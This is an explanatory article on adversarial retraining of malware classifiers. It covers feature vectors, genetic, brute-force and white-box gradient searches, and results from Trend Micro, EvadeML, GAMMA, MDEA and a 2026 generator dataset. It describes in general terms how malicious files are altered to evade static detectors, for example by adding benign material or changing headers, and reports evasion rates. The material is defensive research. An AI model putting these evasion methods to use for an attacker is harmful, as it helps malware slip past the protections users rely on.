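# Adversarial retraining of malware classifiers with genetic search, brute-force search and white-box testing

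## What adversarial retraining of a malware classifier is

Adversarial retraining is a way to make a malware classifier harder to fool. A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a file as malicious or benign, and security products use such models to catch malware that nobody has catalogued yet. Attackers respond by altering malicious files until the model scores them as benign. In adversarial retraining, the defender produces such files first, labels them malicious, adds them to the training data and trains the classifier again. The defender can find them by trying random combinations of changes (brute-force search), by keeping the most promising candidates of each round and recombining them (genetic search), or by using full knowledge of the model (white-box testing).

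### From a file to a verdict

A static classifier classifies a file without running it. On Windows, the file is usually a Portable Executable (PE), which has a few headers that describe the program, followed by sections that hold its code and data. Some neural networks take the file's raw bytes as input. More often, software first computes a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the model receives only that.

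*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is an open dataset of feature vectors for 1.1 million Windows files, and much later research builds on it. Each vector has 2,351 numbers. They encode features such as the count of each of the 256 possible byte values, header fields, the name and size of each section, statistics about readable text, and the functions that the program imports from system libraries. Function names have no fixed list, so a hashing step assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. The current successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,568 numbers per file and covers six file formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. Android classifiers often use simpler features. The well-known DREBIN classifier, for example, uses a 1 or a 0 to record whether an app has a given permission, web address or string.

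Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as which system calls it makes and in what order. It observes behaviour directly but can reach a verdict only after the program has started, whereas a static classifier can stop the program before it runs.

The model computes a score from the vector, commonly between 0 and 1, and the product flags every file whose score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags. Suppose a defender tests a classifier on 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags 930 malicious and 10 benign files, so the TPR is 93% and the FPR is 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.6, the same model flags 980 malicious and 100 benign files, so the TPR is 98% and the FPR is 1%. Because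 both rates depend on the threshold, a TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. In a real case, Anderson and Roth's baseline model caught about 93% of the malware at a threshold of 0.871, with an FPR under 0.1%.

Vendors mostly choose a high threshold to keep the FPR low. Nearly all files on a customer's computer are benign, and an FPR of 1% means 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 benign files. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* that with a high threshold, a malicious file can still look rather suspicious and pass, since the attacker only has to get its score below the threshold.

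### Why an altered file can pass

No general procedure can determine what a program will do without running it. A static classifier therefore relies on indirect signs, many of which concern how a program is packaged. For example, the EMBER vector includes the names of a file's sections. Windows attaches no meaning to these names, but most programs use the customary ones. An attacker can change such details, or add material that the program never uses, without changing how the program behaves. These edits change the vector and may change the score. Anderson and colleagues describe the attacker as looking for features that the model associates with benign files but that do nothing to make a file benign.

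An invented classifier with five yes-or-no features shows the effect. Its score is the sum of the weights of the features present, and its threshold is 0.80.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Requests a permission that benign programs rarely need | +0.50 |
| 2. Contains a string common in malware | +0.45 |
| 3. Contains a string common in benign software | −0.20 |
| 4. Calls the function G | −0.25 |
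| 5. Loads the library L, which contains G | +0.20 |

A malicious program with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.95, and the classifier flags it. When the attacker adds the harmless string, the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the score drops to 0.75, and the file passes. Such a file is called an adversarial sample. An evasion attack is a procedure that produces these samples against a trained classifier.

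In adversarial retraining, the defender adds many malicious files with that string to the training set. The string then no longer separates malware from benign software, so training shrinks its weight. At a weight of −0.05, the altered file scores 0.90 and the classifier catches it again. Feature 4 still has its negative weight, though, which hints at why retraining is difficult.

Real attacks can't change a program as freely as they could change the numbers in a vector. Removing something from a program may break it, so many studies permit only additions. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), Huang, Verma and colleagues at the security company McAfee worked with a detector based on 491 kinds of system call. They let their attack add calls but not delete them.

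### Files and feature vectors

Suppose the attacker next sets feature 4 to 1. The resulting vector, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), scores 0.70, which is low enough to pass, but no working program has this vector because a program that calls G must load the library that contains G. The nearest working program has the vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) and scores 0.90, so the classifier catches it.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) supply the standard vocabulary for this gap in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space is the set of real objects, here files, and the feature space is the set of vectors. A feature mapping φ takes each file z to its vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. A problem-space attack has to produce an actual file z′, and for software there is generally no way to invert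 φ and get a file from the desired vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Different files can share one vector, and some vectors correspond to no file.

An attacker who alters the file itself usually gets a vector x + δ + η, where η represents the other changes needed to keep the program working. In the example, η is the entry for library L. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and their effect can rarely be computed in advance.

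Anyone who designs a problem-space attack must specify four things: which changes to the file are available, which behaviour they must preserve, whether the result would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether it would withstand routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. An adversarial sample is realizable if it is a program that still runs and behaves as before. Nobody can prove in general that two programs behave identically, so researchers test the altered program and treat its behaviour as unchanged if it passes.

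Searching among vectors is still informative because, as Pierazzi and colleagues prove, an evasive file can exist only if an evasive vector exists within the limits that real files impose on the features. An evasive vector does not guarantee an evasive file, as the example shows. A defender can alter a vector with a quick calculation, but producing a realizable sample requires building a file and testing it.

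### What the search can observe

The way an attack proceeds depends on what the searcher can observe of the classifier. With black-box access to scores, the searcher submits a file and receives a number. If a change lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85, the searcher knows it helped, even though the classifier still flags the file. With black-box access to labels only, the searcher would receive "malicious" both times and could not tell that the change helped. With white-box access, the searcher knows the features and the model's parameters and can compute gradients where the model has them. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each feature would move the score.

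NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. Its black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send queries, which return labels or confidence values. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between the two, such as those in which the attacker knows the features but not the model. Older papers do not always use the terms this way. Anderson and colleagues classify attacks in which the attacker sees only the score as "white-box", so their categories cannot be compared directly with those of other papers.

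A defender has white-box access to its own classifier, which is an advantage over most attackers, but this access does not always provide a gradient. Anderson and Roth's baseline model, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees. Its score jumps when a feature crosses a cut-off, so gradient-based methods have no usable gradient. It can also be useful for the defender to search its model from outside, as an attacker without white-box access would have to. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences.

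### The 2018 recommendation and the loop it implies

In its 2018 article *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security*, the security company Trend Micro recommends generating adversarial samples and retraining the classifier on them "continuously throughout the ML system's whole lifecycle". The samples may come from black-box testing, with a genetic algorithm or brute force, or from white-box testing. Trend Micro also recommends other defenses, including hiding the classifier's score from users and making the system harder to probe. The article is a vendor's statement of good practice and also promotes the company's products. It reports how many usable samples the genetic and brute-force searches yielded but gives no detection rate for a retrained model.

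Trend Micro describes the search in some detail and leaves most of the remaining work implicit. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. The defender takes malware that the current classifier detects, generates altered versions and keeps those that score below the threshold.
2. It checks that they still work. Trend Micro ran its candidates in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to see whether they would still execute. Execution is a weaker condition than unchanged behaviour: a file that starts but no longer does any harm would enter the training set with the wrong label.
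3. It adds the surviving samples to the ordinary training data, labelled malicious, and trains the classifier again.
4. It tests the new classifier. Retraining shifts the scores of ordinary files as well, so the defender has to find the threshold that gives the old FPR before it compares anything.
5. It releases the new version.
6. It starts again, because the new model has different weaknesses. Malware and benign software also change over time, a process known as concept drift, and an ageing classifier gets worse even if nobody attacks it.

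The core of this method is older than Trend Micro's article. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes training a neural network on benign and malicious apps, then continuing to train it with adversarial samples as additional malware.

The literature often calls this procedure adversarial training, but strictly that term means something else. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. In adversarial retraining, an evasion attack produces a batch of samples, which the defender adds to the initial training set. In adversarial training proper, the training procedure repeatedly generates new samples against the current model and adjusts the parameters to classify them correctly (formally, a min-max problem). A fixed batch contains samples that evaded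 the old model, and once training has corrected for them, they may reveal little about the new model's weaknesses. Repeating the retraining partly makes up for this, since each release is trained on samples made against its predecessor, but months may pass between releases, while adversarial training proper refreshes its samples throughout a single training run. It therefore needs an attack fast enough to run inside training, and testing every sample in a sandbox at every step would probably be too slow.

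Some papers don't distinguish adversarial training from adversarial retraining. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a 2021 survey, defines adversarial training as retraining a model on generated adversarial examples, and reports that most of the defences it groups under that name generate the examples first and retrain afterwards. Readers of a paper on "adversarial training" for malware therefore have to check the procedure to see whether it means retraining.

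A high detection rate on the samples used in training does not show that the loop has made a classifier more robust. The attack success rate, the share of correctly detected malware that escapes after an attack, would have to fall when somebody attacks the retrained model afresh with the same perturbation budget (the largest amount of change allowed per sample), and preferably with a different kind of search as well. The improvement would also have to outlast the next change in malware, and it must not worsen clean performance, the classifier's results on files that nobody has altered to fool it. Adversarial samples are malware deliberately made to resemble benign files, and Trend Micro's own article warns that malware resembling benign files makes a classifier prone to false positives when it enters the training set. The article gives the example of a malware family that patches a standard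 Windows library, after which some products raised more false alarms.

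## Producing training samples by brute-force and genetic search

To produce training samples, the defender picks a malicious file that the classifier detects (the seed), lists permitted changes and searches for a combination that brings the file's score below the detection threshold. Trend Micro used a list of 32 changes. If the search can apply or omit each one, a seed has 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, which is too many to try. Brute-force search picks combinations without using the scores of earlier attempts, while genetic search uses those scores to choose what to try next.

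### How genetic search works

A candidate is a list of changes to apply to the seed. With six permitted changes, six bits can represent it: 100100 means "apply changes 1 and 4 and omit the rest". The classifier's score for the resulting file serves as the candidate's fitness, the quantity by which the search ranks candidates. Here a lower score is better. The search then runs as follows:

1. **Start.** Draw a population of random candidates, apply each one to the seed and score the resulting files.
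2. **Selection.** Keep the candidates with the best scores as parents.
3. **Crossover.** Cut two parents at the same point and join the front of one to the back of the other.
4. **Mutation.** Flip an occasional bit at random.
5. **Stopping rule.** Score the new candidates and go back to selection, unless a candidate has passed, the budget of rounds or queries has run out, or the best score has stopped improving.

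Suppose the seed scores 0.96 and the threshold is 0.80. Changes 1, 3 and 5 lower the score by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. Changes 2 and 6 raise it by 0.03 and 0.04, and change 4 has no effect. The search uses only the candidates' scores, not these individual effects. It starts with four candidates and keeps two parents per round.

| Round | Candidate | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100100 | random | 0.89 |
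| Start | 001001 | random | 0.94 |
| Start | 010011 | random | 0.98 |
| Start | 011010 | random | 0.88 |
| 1 | 100010 | first three bits of 100100, last three of 011010 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 001100 | first three bits of 011010, last three of 100100, bit 2 flipped | 0.90 |
| 2 | 101010 | first two bits of 100010, last four of 011010 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 010110 | first two bits of 011010, last four of 100010, bit 4 flipped | 0.94 |

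In round 1 the parents are 011010 and 100100, the best of the random candidates. Their child 100010 scores 0.84, better than either parent. In round 2 that child is paired with 011010, the next best among the parents and children, and crossover combines changes 1, 3 and 5 in one candidate. That candidate scores 0.78 and passes, after eight scored files. Only two of the 64 possible strings pass, 101010 and 101110, so random drawing would take 32 attempts on average. The crossover cuts in this example were lucky, and less fortunate ones would have taken a few more rounds.

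Mutation did not affect the outcome here, but the search still requires it because crossover cannot introduce change 3 if no candidate in the population contains it.

Genetic search needs scores, because labels alone would not have distinguished the seven failures from one another. The effects of the changes must also be at least roughly additive. If changes 1, 3 and 5 lowered the score only when all three were present, the scores of incomplete combinations would not help guide the search, and it would do little better than chance.

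None of these scores indicates whether the altered program still works.

### Where Trend Micro's gain comes from

Trend Micro's search begins with a batch of files that each carry a random selection of the 32 changes. The best-scoring files seed the next batch, which recombines their changes and may add new ones. An attacker could stop at the first undetected file, but a defender needs many samples to train on, so the search runs for a set number of rounds, for example 200, and keeps every undetected file it finds.

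This search yielded about one usable file in every 60, meaning one that was both undetected and undamaged. When the researchers ignored the score and tried combinations by brute force, they got one in 500. The article reports that about 3% of the brute-force files were undamaged and 7% went undetected. If the two properties are independent, the usable share is 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, which agrees with one in 500.

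The researchers then used one of these rare successes as the seed for another batch. Again 3% of the files were undamaged, but about half now went undetected. The usable share rose to 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%, or one file in 67.

The share of undamaged files did not change, so the whole gain, a factor of about seven, comes from evading the classifier more often. Starting again from a success also did nearly as well as the full genetic search, with a success rate of one in 67 against one in 60. This suggests that much of the benefit of genetic search comes from building on earlier successes. A search without scores can do that too, once it has found its first success after about 500 attempts.

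When half of the files already pass, better guidance can at most double the yield. But 97% of the files are lost because the changes break them, so a list of safer changes could increase the yield many times over.

The saving looks even smaller if the sandbox is the slowest step. If the defender scores every file first and sends only the undetected ones to the sandbox, brute force needs 500 scores and about 35 sandbox runs (7% of 500) for one usable sample, while the search from a successful seed needs 67 scores and about 33 sandbox runs. The search mostly saves classifier queries, which take a defender little time on its own model, and saves hardly any sandbox time.

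These results rest on figures from the vendor Trend Micro, which nobody appears to have replicated. Trend Micro does not disclose the classifier, the number of seeds or the 32 changes, so replication would be difficult. The yields also count files without measuring how varied they are. Samples bred from one successful sample share most of its changes, so a thousand of them may train a classifier against only one weakness.

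### What other searches optimise, and at what cost

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presented EvadeML, an older system that runs a genetic search against two PDF malware classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. Its fitness function includes the check that a file still works. EvadeML mutates a document by deleting, inserting or replacing objects, the units that make up a PDF, and takes the new objects from benign documents. It doesn't use crossover because mutation alone was enough.

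The search sends each variant to the classifier and to a sandbox, which opens it in a PDF reader and records whether it contacts the same network addresses as the original. If the variant keeps its malicious behaviour, its fitness against PDFrate is the classifier's threshold, 0.5, minus its score. A variant that has lost the behaviour gets the lowest possible fitness, and the search replaces it with the original file or a good earlier variant. A positive fitness therefore means that the classifier labels the file benign and the file is still malicious.

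EvadeML uses a population of 48 and at most 20 generations, so one search examines up to about 960 candidates. It found evasive variants for all 500 seeds against both classifiers, taking an average of 16 minutes per seed for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost on a desktop computer. The sandbox took most of that time, testing about 1,000 files an hour on 16 virtual machines.

Xu and colleagues drew those 500 seeds from 10,980 malicious PDFs, of which only 1,414 showed malicious network activity in their sandbox. A defender who generates training data this way and insists on verified behaviour therefore trains only on malware that runs in its test environment. Behaviour also varied between runs, so a single sandbox run can reject a sample that works. When the researchers ran each seed ten times, the most reliable signature they found (web requests and host look-ups) took its usual form in 95%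 of runs on average, but in only half of the runs for the least consistent file.

The number of samples can also exaggerate their variety. EvadeML produced 16,985 variants that evaded PDFrate, but they came from only 72 sequences of mutations because the search replays sequences that worked on earlier seeds. One insertion was enough for 155 of the 500 seeds. The samples also depended on which model was attacked. Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 seeds, but those made to evade PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) later used EvadeML with the same settings in research on retraining PDF classifiers.

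Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the score, as Trend Micro recommends, might make their attack infeasible. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that a searcher can build a substitute score from yes-or-no answers. The method applies random changes to a file one after another and counts the steps until the classifier accepts the file and the steps until the sandbox no longer observes malicious behaviour. If one series of changes breaks the malware at step 6 and gets it accepted at step 9, the gap is three steps. A series with a gap of one step is closer to success, and a series in which acceptance comes before breakage contains an evasive file. The searcher can rank candidates by this gap and keep the most promising.

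On the same 500 PDFs, this search also evaded both classifiers every time. Dang and colleagues found it up to 80 times more efficient than a brute-force baseline that makes and tests random changes until one passes. The difference was clearest when they made Hidost stricter and allowed only 2,500 queries. The guided search then succeeded for 62% of the files, compared with 8% for the baseline. It even outperformed EvadeML, which could use real scores. They attribute this partly to the information from the sandbox. EvadeML gives every broken file the same lowest fitness, whereas the gap also measures how close a file is to breaking.

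Guided search showed a much larger advantage in Dang and colleagues' work (a factor of up to 80) than in Trend Micro's (about eight), but the two figures measure different things. Trend Micro counted usable files per file generated, while Dang and colleagues measured the effort needed to find a first success. The file formats and permitted changes also differ. Guidance helps less where random changes often succeed, because there is little effort to save.

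GAMMA, the attack that Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, introduced, avoids the sandbox altogether. It only adds material from benign programs, in places where the altered program will never execute it. Since nothing in the original code changes, Demetrio and colleagues treat the behaviour as preserved by design. A candidate here is a vector s of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which gives the fraction of one piece of benign material to add. The search minimises

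F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s), subject to q ≤ T,

where x is the original program, x ⊕ s is the program with the additions, f is the classifier's score and C(s) is the number of added bytes. The weight λ sets the price of size, q counts the queries and T is the query budget. EvadeML stops at any file that passes and works, whereas GAMMA also looks for a small one.

Demetrio and colleagues used a population of 10 and varied the limit on queries from 10 to 510 per file. They used 500 malicious files to attack an EMBER-trained tree ensemble and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Before the attack, the tree ensemble detected 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 3.9%, and MalConv detected 69% at 3.5%. With about 500 queries and almost no penalty on size, the stronger of two versions of the attack cut detection to 14% for the tree ensemble and 4% for MalConv, adding an average of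 1,227 KB and 935 KB to the files, respectively. With a larger size penalty, the attack added only about 360 KB, but detection fell only to 57% and 39%. These false positive rates are far above what vendors accept, and the attack would probably have been easier at a vendor's higher detection threshold.

GAMMA worked about as well with only the classifier's labels as with its scores. With labels only, it tries random additions until a file evades detection and then shrinks the addition. After 30 queries the tree ensemble detected 31% of the files, and after 500 it detected 21%, against 22% for the score-guided search with a moderate penalty on size. The label-only search added more material, 830 KB against 643 KB. Random bytes had little effect however many the researchers added, so in this setting the choice of material mattered more than the choice of search.

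GAMMA appeals to defenders because it addresses the breakage that ruined 97% of Trend Micro's files. This could save a lot of time. Demetrio and colleagues measured about 0.6 seconds for one query to the tree ensemble, and Dang and colleagues measured about 45 seconds for one sandbox test. The sandbox figure is for PDFs, so the comparison is rough, but at those rates Trend Micro's brute-force search would take 5 minutes of queries and 26 minutes of sandbox testing for each usable sample.

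Avoiding the sandbox limits the variety of the samples, since they all carry the same kind of alteration. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that a defender might detect the attack by its side effects, such as an excessive number of sections. A classifier retrained on these files might learn that side effect and remain vulnerable to other changes.

### MDEA and the value of evolved samples for training

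These searches show that evasive files are easy to find, but not whether evolved samples make better training data than randomly altered ones. Wang and Miikkulainen (2020) tested this in *MDEA*. Their system alternates between evolving samples against a classifier and retraining the classifier on the samples that evade it, a small version of the loop that Trend Micro recommends.

In the MDEA study, the training set for MalConv contained 7,371 malicious Windows files from the malware repository VirusShare and 6,917 benign files from websites. Each candidate in MDEA is an ordered sequence of changes, each with a parameter such as the amount of data to add. The ten classes of change include editing header information, adding unused content, and packing, which compresses or encodes a program. Crossover takes each change in a sequence from either parent with equal probability. Mutation shuffles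 the order of the changes and occasionally replaces one. The search for each file ends when the model's output reaches a target or after a set number of generations.

Some changes, such as removing a file's digital signature, are irreversible. If a line of candidates makes one early, its descendants can't undo it and remain stuck with a poor combination. Wang and Miikkulainen call this the dead species problem. In one comparison, a line that had made two irreversible changes fell clearly behind a normal one. Wang and Miikkulainen gave these changes a very low probability, which raised average accuracy by 1% but, as they acknowledge, only delayed the problem.

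The problem can't arise in the six-bit example, because the search builds every candidate from the seed, so switching a bit back to 0 removes the change. MDEA's published algorithm also seems to apply each sequence to the file it started from. The problem may therefore arise between cycles, if files that the search has already altered become new starting points. A defender can avoid this by keeping the original files and starting every cycle from them.

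Evolution took around 24 hours per cycle and training around 10 hours, on a server with four graphics processors. After ten rounds, or about 12 days, accuracy on the validation set had risen from 90% to about 93%. As a control, Wang and Miikkulainen added randomly altered malware to the training set, and accuracy never exceeded 91.2%. They conclude that the improvement came from the evolved samples rather than just from having more data.

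The control is the best feature of the study, since Trend Micro offers nothing comparable, but the difference it shows is small. The validation set held a tenth of the 14,288 files, or about 1,430. The rise from 90% to 93% corresponds to about 43 files, and the 1.8-point advantage over random changes to about 26. Sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples, the 1.8-point advantage would be less than two standard errors of the difference. Both models presumably classified the same files, so a file-by-file comparison could give a firmer answer, but the paper contains none and reports no repeated runs. Its discussion lists an analysis of randomly modified malware as future work.

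Wang and Miikkulainen also used the validation set repeatedly while the system evolved, which can inflate its results. To guard against this, they set aside 100 malicious files that played no part in training or evolution, but they do not report how the model did on them. With only 100 files, a score of 93% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and a test set without benign files cannot measure false alarms. The headline figure is accuracy, which combines errors on malware and on benign files, so readers cannot tell whether the retrained model would catch more malware at an FPR that a vendor could accept.

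More importantly, the paper doesn't report the attack success rate on the retrained model. The validation set appears to consist of ordinary files, so the rise to 93% is a gain in clean performance, but Wang and Miikkulainen describe their results as evidence of robustness. Because each cycle attacks the latest model afresh, they could have reported the share of detected malware that evaded the classifier in each cycle, which would have shown whether evasion was getting harder. They also report no test of whether the altered files still worked.

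A later study, *Evolutionary Deep-Learning Malware Classifiers*, leaves the same gap. In it, Didi and Nitschke evolved both the classifiers and the altered samples. They bred a population of 150 neural networks using 77 numerical features per file, altered 80% of the dataset, retrained the networks, and repeated the cycle whenever detection accuracy passed a threshold. The evolved networks reached a validation accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a conventional network with the MalConv architecture.

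That comparison changes two things, since the conventional network had neither an evolved design nor altered training samples. Without a test of evolved networks on unaltered data, the contribution of the adversarial samples is unknown. Didi and Nitschke altered only the feature vectors and did not measure attack success either.

### Generators and their output in 2026

Defenders can now use existing generators instead of writing a search from scratch. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five of them on real Windows malware and published the results. GAMMA uses genetic search. AMG can use a learned policy, but in this study it picked changes at random, which is a form of brute force. The other three, MAB-Malware, Pesidious and MalwareTotal, learn which changes to make from the outcomes of earlier attempts.

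The researchers kept at most one altered version of each source file. They usually chose the one with the lowest score from the EMBER classifier, and preferred files that had not grown much. This gave them 44,347 samples labelled by malware family and 33,596 labelled by type. Where EMBER had detected the source file, the altered version evaded it 98.4% of the time in the first group and 92.2% in the second. These rates reflect the best result from several generators, so no single generator achieved them.

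EMBER was also easy to evade. At the chosen threshold, it detected only 42.1% of the unaltered family-labelled malware, while the newer EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6%. Generators targeting EMBER2024 had a relatively low success rate, and Košťál and Jureček found none that could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. Success rates from 2021 and earlier therefore don't reliably indicate how many samples a defender can expect from a search against a current model.

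Of the five generators, GAMMA lowered EMBER's scores the most on the type-labelled files, even though Košťál and Jureček had aimed it at MalConv. But it also increased the size of those files by more than 1,000% on average. MalwareTotal achieved the largest drop in score for a given increase in size. MAB-Malware was the fastest, although the researchers could not give reliable running times because they shared the server with other users. They also caution that they adapted the tools and did not set out to rank them.

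Košťál and Jureček chose AMG's random mode because, in its developers' tests, random changes evaded 11.65% of commercial antivirus checks on average, against 2.31% for the learned policy. In Košťál and Jureček's own runs, tools tuned to EMBER also had less success against commercial products than tools tuned to other classifiers. A search tuned to one model finds that model's weaknesses, which is useful for retraining it, but a defender who wants protection against attackers with other targets has reason to include some samples from random search.

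Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the samples in the dataset still work. They considered this out of scope and relied on the generators, all of which were designed to preserve behaviour. They acknowledge that the output can still be faulty, and they found several failures without running any files. Pesidious returned the same altered file for many different inputs, 2,143 times in the type-labelled set alone, and sometimes returned the input unchanged. AMG produced some files of more than a gigabyte. The researchers replaced the faulty Pesidious files and dropped the oversized ones, but a file with a valid format may still not run. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a similarly simple precaution, which is to compare each output with its original and discard unchanged files.

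Košťál and Jureček also trained new classifiers with some of the adversarial samples in the training data. Baseline classifiers trained without these samples missed 26.1% of the family-labelled adversarial samples and 72.9% of the type-labelled ones. Adding correctly labelled adversarial samples reduced both rates. When the researchers labelled the samples as benign instead, adding an amount equal to 0.5% of the training data raised the miss rate for family-labelled samples to 92.8%, while performance on ordinary files hardly changed. Defenders who make their own samples know that the seeds were malicious, but those who collect altered files from elsewhere and let another classifier label them risk training on malware labelled as benign.

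Unlike MDEA, this experiment measures how many adversarial samples evade the retrained classifier. However, the test samples came from the same generators as the training samples and were made before the retraining. The drop in evasion shows that a classifier can learn to recognise further samples from generators whose output it was trained on. Košťál and Jureček did not run the generators again on the retrained classifiers, so their result does not show how quickly a new search would find other ways to evade detection.

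## Producing samples and testing the model with white-box access

A defender with white-box access to a neural network can use gradients to choose changes, without the trial and error of genetic or brute-force search.

White-box access can be used to produce training samples and to test a finished model before release. Training can take hundreds of thousands of adversarial samples, so each one has to take little compute to produce, and a sample that only comes close to passing is still useful. Testing takes far fewer samples, but the attack has to be as strong as possible, because a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

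### The min-max formula

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's output for the vector x is from the correct label y, so it is large for malware that the model scores as benign. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each malicious vector instead:

min_θ E [ max_{x̄ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x̄, y) ]

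Here S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization is an evasion attack that searches, with the parameters fixed, for the permitted version with the highest loss. The outer minimization is training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even on that version. Changing the parameters can change which version is worst, so the attack has to run again as training proceeds.

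Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) brought this formula from image recognition to malware in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. They applied the inner maximum only to malicious files and left benign ones unchanged, since developers of benign software don't want it flagged.

Danskin's theorem justifies alternating between the two halves. If the inner search finds a true maximum and the loss is smooth in the parameters, an ordinary training step on that sample also lowers the worst-case loss. No practical search guarantees a true maximum for a neural network, so a model trained against a weak inner attack may have a low loss on the samples that attack finds and a high loss on others. The formula also offers no protection against changes the defender left out of S(x).

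### Gradient steps and yes-or-no features

For continuous features, the usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with no change, δ = 0, and repeats one update:

δ ← Proj( δ + α · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. If a step leaves the permitted range, Proj moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. A common variant, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses only the sign of each derivative, so every feature moves by the same amount.

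This suits images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. An app either has a permission or lacks it, so a value of 0.48 means nothing. With such features, an attack must either round its fractional result to 0s and 1s or flip whole features from the start. Many attacks are also only allowed to add features.

An invented linear classifier shows what each approach does. It adds up the weights of the features present and flags any score above 0.80.

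| Feature | Weight | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.18 | 0 |

The file scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, so the attack has to lower the score by at least 0.30, and it may only add features 3, 4 and 5. In a linear model, the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is its weight, so the best feature to add is the one with the most negative weight. Adding feature 3 lowers the score to 0.85, which the classifier still flags. Adding feature 4 as well lowers it to 0.63, and the file passes. The attack needs at least two additions because no single one lowers the score by more than 0.25. A search without access to the weights could have found the same pair, but it would have had to try each feature on its own to prove that one addition is not enough.

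FGSM with a step of 0.12 raises features 3, 4 and 5 together. After four steps each is at 0.48, and the score is 1.10 − 0.48 × 0.65 = 0.788, below the threshold. But rounding at 0.5 sets all three back to 0, which returns the score to 1.10. After a fifth step they reach 0.60, and rounding sets all three to 1. The file then passes with a score of 0.45, although any two of the three additions would have been enough. Randomised rounding draws a separate cut-off for each feature. After four steps it would set each feature to 1 with a probability of 0.48, so about 47% of draws would set at least two features to 1 and succeed.

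For the outer half, the defender trains on the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), labelled malicious. Suppose this shrinks the weights of features 3 and 4 to −0.10 each. The sample now scores 0.90, and the classifier detects it. With the best pair of additions, which includes feature 5, the sample scores 0.82, still too high to pass. With all three additions it scores 0.72 and passes, so training has raised the number of additions needed from two to three. Whether that makes the model robust depends on the perturbation budget.

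In a neural network, the derivatives change after every flip, so flipping the feature with the largest derivative first is only a rule of thumb. If it fails, another combination of flips may still succeed.

### Early results on yes-or-no features

Al-Dujaili and colleagues represented each Windows program by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function that appeared in their dataset. Their attacks could add any number of features and remove none. A program that uses 100 of the functions therefore has 2²²⁶⁶¹ permitted versions, far too many to enumerate. They compared four ways of searching them, each with 50 steps:

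- **dFGSM** takes fractional FGSM steps and rounds the result at a fixed cut-off.
- **rFGSM** takes the same steps and rounds with random cut-offs.
- **BGA** (bit gradient ascent) flips, at each step, every feature whose derivative is at least the length of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of features.
- **BCA** (bit coordinate ascent) flips one feature per step, the one with the largest derivative.

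They trained one network with each method, one on unaltered files, and one with an older attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output instead of the loss. Then they ran all five attacks on all six networks. The table gives the percentage of 3,800 malicious test files that evaded detection.

| Training | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
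| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

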